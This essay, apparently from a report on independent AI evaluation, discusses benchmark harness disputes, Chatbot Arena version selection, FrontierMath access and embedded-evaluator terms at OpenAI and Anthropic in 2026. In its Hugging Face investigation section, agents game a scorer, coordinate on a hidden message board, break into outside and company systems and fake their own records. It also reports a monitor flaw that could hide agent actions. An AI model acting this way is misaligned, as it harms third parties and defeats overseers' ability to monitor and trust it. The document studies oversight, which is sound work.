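The model got a modest score in the standard harness and a nearly perfect one with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, an outsider, designed the games, set the human baseline and ran the model in both harnesses. OpenAI contributed the memory features, which any customer can use. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it, so the gap between the scores is not evidence that either organisation is biased.

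In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its own memory features, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a motive to prefer the higher score, but anyone with access to the model and the public games could test the claim without having to trust the company.

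François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies are less equal if each uses its own settings, but found this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

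There is good reason for his distinction, because a high score with a custom harness may reflect what its programmers knew about the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's account of its own product, claims almost full marks for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%.

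An outsider who tests every model in the same harness can also favour some models over others. If the harness deletes preserved reasoning, the score of a model trained to rely on it drops more than the score of a model trained without that feature.

#### Mismatched comparisons

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with clear labels, including every level of reasoning effort it tested. Comparing figures from different conditions can still mislead readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

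The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 had a similar flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's semi-private games with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores on the two sets of games were 13.3% and 7.8%.

The developer also chooses which correct figure to advertise. OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement with a score of 98.6%, which matches Astra's result at maximum effort. The published version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9%, the best result across the six effort levels. The difference is small because all six scores were high. In the standard harness, OpenAI could have chosen among scores ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%.

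Other numbers in the announcement changed after publication. The magazine Fortune compared archived copies and found five revised figures, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's figure for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

Two Stanford researchers call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, offers the more innocent explanation that the model version, harness and grading often change until the last hours before a launch. Two of Anthropic's scores on another benchmark also went up, so not every revision helped OpenAI. Without a record of all the runs, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Chen suggests that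 companies at least state what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### Who owns the test

The mathematics benchmark in that dispute was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was keeping some of them back as a holdout set.

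In that announcement, OpenAI said its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. Epoch gave explanations for the gap that did not involve OpenAI exploiting its access. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model think for longer, and the two organisations used different versions of the problem set. The public o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

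The problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI could provide better evidence. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on equally difficult withheld ones. This comparison uses the same model, harness and grader for both sets, so none of them could explain a difference.

The owner of a test also has a duty to correct it. Epoch published a revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. An honest developer and an honest outsider who both used the old answer key would have agreed on many wrong marks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Outsiders can also find faults in a test. Epoch, which does not own SWE-bench Verified, now labels it "Flawed", and according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its own runs use only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its computers.

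#### Blinded voters and a choice of versions

The leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses blinded judges. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote and ranks the models by their wins. The voters have no ties to the developers and have cast millions of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, argued that developers could influence the Chatbot Arena ranking. Some companies had tested many unreleased versions privately and could then publish only the best one. The study counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

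This inflates the winning score, as it did for the best of the 100 versions. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after the release would remove this inflation if the leaderboard excluded the earlier ones. But if some versions really did please voters more than others, the winner would keep that advantage even if it was no better at anything else.

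LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the study's figures and said that its rules let any developer test unreleased models. It also argued that testing several versions helps companies find the one that people prefer. This is a fair description of product development, but the objection remains that the published score comes from a selected version.

Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that the public could not use. Blinding the voters could not have prevented such a substitution. According to The Next Web, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results.

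### A developer that rates its own research

Sometimes there is no outside score to compare with the developer's. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

An AI judge may favour its own work or undervalue it, so we cannot assume that 26% is too high. If the raters had the same bias throughout, the steep rise would still be meaningful even if the figures themselves were wrong. The rise would be less trustworthy if newer models also left more impressive records of what they had done. To check this, an outsider would need to rate a sample of the same projects without knowing the month or the model, but only Anthropic has the records.

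The index is compatible with the rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues because Anthropic measured supervised work inside the company, while the agents in that study had to answer an open question almost entirely on their own. The two groups of judges disagree more about which work to look at than about how to judge the same work.

### What differed besides the judge

The comparisons vary in how closely they resemble a paired clinical assessment.

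| Comparison | Same work judged twice? | Were the judges blinded? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests and maintainers | Yes | Maintainers, partly | Standards for good code |
| AI-assisted review and engineers on SWE-bench Pro | Yes | No | Expertise and method |
| AI reviewers and researchers on the agents' papers | Partly, since some AI reviews were of drafts | No | Expertise and a stake in the question |
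| Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No | Only the rule on cheating |
| Two harnesses for Astra | No, new runs | Automatic scoring | What the model could remember |
| OpenAI and Epoch on o3 | No, new runs | Automatic scoring | Model version, harness and problems |

For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and Astra's puzzle scores, a single outside organisation produced all the figures. A conflict of interest therefore cannot explain the gaps between them, which are larger than most gaps between a developer's figure and an outsider's. So when a company reports 25% and an outsider reports 10%, the gap alone is weak evidence that the company was biased.

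A true equivalent of the paired clinical assessments would have the developer's graders and outside graders mark the same outputs against the same criteria, with neither group knowing which model produced them. None of these studies did that.

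## How outside evaluation of AI is arranged in 2026: access, money, publication and law

An outsider can rescore a company's AI outputs only if the company shares them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to arrange for evaluators to work inside their offices, on terms the companies largely set. Each arrangement is a single case, so it can show what an evaluator was able to see and publish, but not how well such arrangements work in general.

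### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents with impossible tasks tried to trick the automatic scorer instead. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them shared ideas on an improvised message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

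The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They kept looking for other methods because they believed the scorer would also check the record of each run and disqualify them. OpenAI had apparently not built that check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access and agreed seven questions with them, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid what they were doing. Six closely matched questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

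OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of such message boards, which began in May, and what they did after 13 July, when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and the origins of the behaviour in training were also out of scope. The three researchers had six days on site. METR had wanted investigators to look for the origins of the behaviour, which it thought could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

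OpenAI's own report covered the full two months but in less depth, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The METR team did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

#### What the investigators could see

At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent wrote and did. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers were like a committee that sees only reported events. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

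The researchers then chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the run each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps. A check like this can show whether a file is complete, which judging the same file again cannot do.

The researchers also could not question the model most involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Some agents had practised faking their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious. A skilful fake might leave no trace, but if there were any, the researchers would have expected to find some half-successful attempts too.

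Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The researchers worked for a different organisation from the developer, but GPT-5.6 Sol was the developer's own model and one of those involved in the attack. Wijk told reporters that the researchers' AI-generated analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages.

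#### Payment and redaction

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though the team used free credits for OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. The credits were a research expense rather than income, but the team could not have read the transcripts in six days without them.

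OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the team paraphrased other passages. The team could warn readers if a redaction hid something important, and it reported no such redactions beyond those described in the text.

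In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their findings. Because METR is funded by donations, it avoids DeAngelo's problem of the client who threatens to take its fees elsewhere, but a developer can still decline to invite it back. If Moore and colleagues are right, most auditors never notice such pressure, so the team deserves credit for writing it down.

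### A second pilot with weaker publication rights

METR and Redwood took part in a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied devices that never left the building.

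The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. An outsider with only public access would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The two organisations therefore had deeper technical access than in their earlier evaluation at the company that summer, but weaker rights to tell readers what was missing. Their publication rights depended on what they negotiated each time.

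### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They are meant to watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. The company acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

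Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and pays it directly, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its model Claude. Accenture sells services built on Claude, including a security product that it launched with Anthropic.

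The fee may matter little if DeAngelo's argument about audit firms applies here. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A firm of that size would lose far more from a scandal than from losing one client. But Faculty is much smaller than Accenture, its parent, so Anthropic's business may matter far more to it.

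Accenture's existing business is a bigger concern than the fee. DeAngelo assumed that an auditor's other clients would punish it for leniency. But part of Accenture's other business is selling Claude, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt those sales.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the appointment. They wanted embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

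- AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- Their pay should not depend on what they find.

Accenture does not appear to meet the second condition at Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a comparable partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic one, so it would have a similar difficulty at OpenAI.

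Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic said it would add other evaluators. Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would use its own money. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

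The four drug companies that wanted a joint monitoring committee had the same trouble finding experts without ties to any of them. But the kinds of ties differ. An outsider can more easily identify and forbid a signed contract to sell a developer's product than a network of acquaintances.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. Within weeks OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood.

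Two of the three say OpenAI told them they were fired for their contact with evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Wang, the third, says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and had tried to have it switched off.

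OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a post on X, reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the three researchers had repeatedly broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

The two accounts overlap. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter also described the alleged offence as sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It is still disputed whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether this was the real reason they were fired. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak instead attributes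 his dismissal to his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence behind the dismissals. The case still matters for evaluation because embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. If OpenAI had good grounds but did not explain them, careful staff might still decide that talking to an evaluator is not worth the risk. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already more afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this effect.

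### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the pilots' terms give less.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing. The other terms are as follows:

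- OpenAI approves each member of the team. It can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can state whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
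- The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The last term could matter most, because it lets Transluce take a disagreement directly to this committee. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it is less independent of OpenAI than the FDA is of drug companies.

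Transluce's terms ban publishing results about internal models, which are an important group. The model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so under those terms the public would not have learned how it performed.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The team will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developer and that no model has tried to do so inside the company. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

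Apollo's use of conversations with employees is more restricted. It can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish testimony that it can't establish independently. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, they must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

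METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, although it will publish some findings. Its role is therefore closer to a consultant's than to an outcome validator's. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

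Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over the assessors' staff, access and scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also points out that no assessor can read employees' Slack messages.

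OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also has a legitimate reason for caution, because evaluators who work for several companies could leak secrets to a competitor. That risk would justify secure devices and staff checks, but it does less to explain why none of the four pilots tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic includes this among an embedded evaluator's tasks.

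### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, so taxpayers rather than developers or donors pay for its evaluations. Anthropic lists AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among the outside organisations that test Anthropic's models.

Public money makes the British institute financially independent of developers, but it has no right to see their models and relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. When the British and American institutes tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

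The institute's employer, the British government, also has other interests. In 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to bring their technology into public services. A government that wants a company's investment has its own reason to avoid a quarrel with that company, though the agreements do not show that the government influences the institute's results.

### The terms side by side

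The table compares the engagements whose terms are clearest. In every case the developer decided whether the evaluator could come in.

| Engagement | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Access and time | Control over publication | Could a finding stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | METR took no payment; OpenAI gave credits | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers; six days | OpenAI could redact; the team could flag important redactions | No |
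| METR and Redwood on monitoring | OpenAI, by agreement | METR takes no payment for such work | Internal code and some staff; three weeks | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact without disclosure | No, but OpenAI says it fixed the main flaws |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Promised to be comparable to an employee's; details unsettled | No agreed standard | No such power announced |
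| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and records; six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal models | Only through OpenAI's board committee |
| UK AISI | Developer agrees to testing | UK taxpayers | Set by agreement | Set by agreement | No |

No evaluator in the table can order a developer to do anything. A data monitoring committee cannot give orders to a drug's sponsor either, but the sponsor still needs a regulator's approval before it can sell the drug.

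None of these evaluators is blinded, so they know whom a finding would embarrass. The pilots do give them more information about each case than most AI evaluators had before.

### What the law requires

Most of the new American laws provide for AI evaluators but do not require anyone to use them. These evaluators, called independent verification organisations, are expert bodies licensed to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws passed and proposed by the autumn of 2026.

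| Measure | Status | Does it compel an outside evaluation? | Does it license evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No | Yes, through a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | No | Auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Sets up a pilot | State can select up to five organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Requires qualified auditors |
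| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in the US Congress | Would do so every six months | Would do so through the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | In force | Not routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Commission can appoint experts |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise one, with exceptions | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories promise one | No |

California's SB 813 lets an organisation earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers are free to ignore designated organisations, so the designation cannot get an evaluator into a company that refuses. It might still help a customer or a court tell a serious evaluator from one that favours developers.

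Illinois goes further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an annual independent audit, from 2028, of how they assess catastrophic risks. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining it. But Gujarat also legally required its most polluting plants to hire auditors, and the auditors often filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them. The Illinois rule could have the same weakness if developers can pick a lenient auditor.

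The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessments with federal licensing. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A separate federal draft would have CAISI license most of the evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues criticise these measures for focusing on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They argue that the same model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They have a stake in this, since all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and a wider mandate would mean more work for evaluators. Their example is still good, because laboratory findings about a model may be a poor guide to how it treats applicants.

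#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models but lets them run the evaluations themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the information a developer provides is not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

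The Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the arrangements here, this gives an outside evaluation the clearest legal route to stopping a model. However, the Commission decides when to use its power, and a developer it never investigates may never undergo an outside evaluation.

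The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own evaluations. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because of the second exception, the shortage of evaluators affects what signatories must do to comply with the code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

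#### The White House accord

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some effect.

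According to thezvi, OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. The pilots seem closer to meeting the accord, which asks for independent assessments of safety controls, than to meeting that promise. A drug company that had registered an endpoint could not so easily replace it with one it had met.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced the pilots. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce records and let the other side question its employees, including those not on an approved list. But it will do so only after something has gone wrong, and the case may take years.

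## What third-party AI evaluation would need to match the separation in medicine

Medicine separates designers from judges through several practices, and an AI evaluator could copy some without the others. The table lists nine requirements. Medicine itself doesn't meet all of them, because a drug's sponsor usually chooses and pays the trial's committees and writes up the results.

| Requirement | Medical practice it copies | Evidence that it helps |
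|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria fixed before results | Trial registration | Moderate: far fewer heart trials succeeded afterwards, but other things changed too |
| 2. Access to all cases | Central assessment of every patient | Clear in arithmetic, but very few trials test it directly |
| 3. Blinded graders | Blinded adjudication | Good that knowing the treatment can sway assessors, conflicting on how much |
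| 4. Graders whose errors differ from the reward's | A second assessor who judges alone | Good that shared errors weaken a second opinion, thin on how to avoid them |
| 5. Tests kept out of training, with few retests | Hiding interim results from the sponsor | Strong in theory and small experiments |
| 6. A monitor who can call a halt | Data monitoring committee | Case histories and small experiments |
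| 7. Raw records for reanalysis | Patient-level data and inspections | Case histories |
| 8. Selection and payment outside the developer's control | A regulator funded by compulsory fees | One strong randomised experiment, on pollution audits |
| 9. A right to publish | A monitoring board that can contact the government | Case histories |

### Criteria fixed before results

An evaluator can copy trial registration by recording a plan before testing begins. Kalkar and colleagues want the plan to state the question, the exact version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator must justify any later change and report planned and exploratory tests separately. Exploratory tests are still useful, because few plans would have included a test for agents that share ideas on an improvised message board.

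For a coding agent, the plan should also specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated, which greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the plan goes to the bodies that select and oversee the evaluator. A public register would do more, because readers could notice an evaluation that began but never produced a report.

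The rubric experiment showed that fixing criteria early does not make them good. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own criteria, not just check the ones a company has selected. Auditors can also choose bad measures, so Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate standards body set minimum requirements. Evaluators would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

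### Access to all cases

Suppose an AI company has a million transcripts of its agents at work, and its monitoring software has flagged 2,000 of them. If 1% of the other 998,000 contain misconduct, an evaluator who reads only the flagged transcripts will miss almost 10,000 cases.

If 1% of the transcripts that a monitor leaves unflagged contain misconduct, an evaluator who draws 300 of them at random should find about three cases. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and one case is enough to prove that the monitor misses some misconduct.

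This assumes that the evaluator recognises misconduct when they read it. If they miss half the cases, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and they need about 600 transcripts to get back to 95%. Someone can slip known cases into the sample to measure how many cases evaluators miss. Kalkar and colleagues recommend such hidden tests, which they borrow from forensic laboratories.

The evaluator has to draw the sample itself, and the list it draws from has to be complete. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack checked their file by tracing random messages back to the runs that produced them.

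#### Rare harms and harms that nobody observes

Random sampling works badly for rare events. If one transcript in 100,000 contains misconduct, the evaluator needs to sample about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Only AI readers could get through that many, and they make errors too.

Evaluators can't observe some harms because they happen after the conversation ends or haven't happened yet. A company can't wait for a biological attack to learn whether its safeguards work, so evaluators have to stage the situation and are again measuring a proxy. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from such results beyond the settings tested. An outsider can confirm that the developer measured the proxy honestly, but nobody can yet act as the outcome validator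 for these harms.

#### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reason to worry that full access would expose trade secrets and customers' conversations. To manage this risk instead of refusing access, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends controlled access to a model's internals, with layered defences against cyberattacks and dishonest insiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, evaluators who mishandle secrets could lose their licence.

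These measures restrict what evaluators can take away but let them choose which cases to read. Hospitals do something similar when they redact patients' files for an adjudication committee.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company that objects to a request for information should suggest an alternative. An arbitrator would then make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records.

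Access to customer data is harder to arrange. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, asks for the access of a highly privileged employee, except to customers' sensitive data. Much of the harm to users would appear in customers' conversations, which a broad reading of that exception would exclude. Evaluators would then need copies without names or a way to analyse the originals inside the company.

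#### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models.
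- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, and they examine risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

An AAL-1 auditor is roughly like a committee that judges the files hospitals send it. Medicine does not reach AAL-4 either, since the FDA inspects few trial sites. The levels help readers decide how far to trust a favourable report. But a high level of access would not by itself prevent an auditor from favouring a company or making the same mistakes as the company's grader.

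### Graders who don't know whose work they are judging

Blinding is probably the cheapest requirement to adopt, because an evaluator needs no new law or institution for it.

1. The evaluator gives the same prompts to the model under test, an older version of it and several competitors.
2. Software removes names and other labels, puts the answers into one format and shuffles them.
3. Graders score each answer.
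4. Afterwards, they guess which model wrote it.

The last step is to test whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer, since they may recognise a model's style. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. Better guesses are harder to interpret, because graders may identify the best model from the quality of its answers rather than its style.

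An evaluator could have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style. This is reasonable when graders only check facts, although the rewriting can introduce errors. It makes less sense when they also judge clarity. Human graders or a judge from an unrelated model family may then be better, particularly because AI judges that recognised their own code favoured it more.

Embedded evaluators cannot be blinded, because they work in the developer's offices. They could instead collect complete records and remove identifying details, as the hospital does in a drug trial, and a second group elsewhere would classify the cases. Removing identifying details from agents' transcripts means replacing the names of internal tools and projects, which takes more work than removing a label from an answer. Blinding matters most where the criteria leave room for judgement, and adds little when the question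 is whether a program runs or crashes.

### Graders whose errors differ from the reward's

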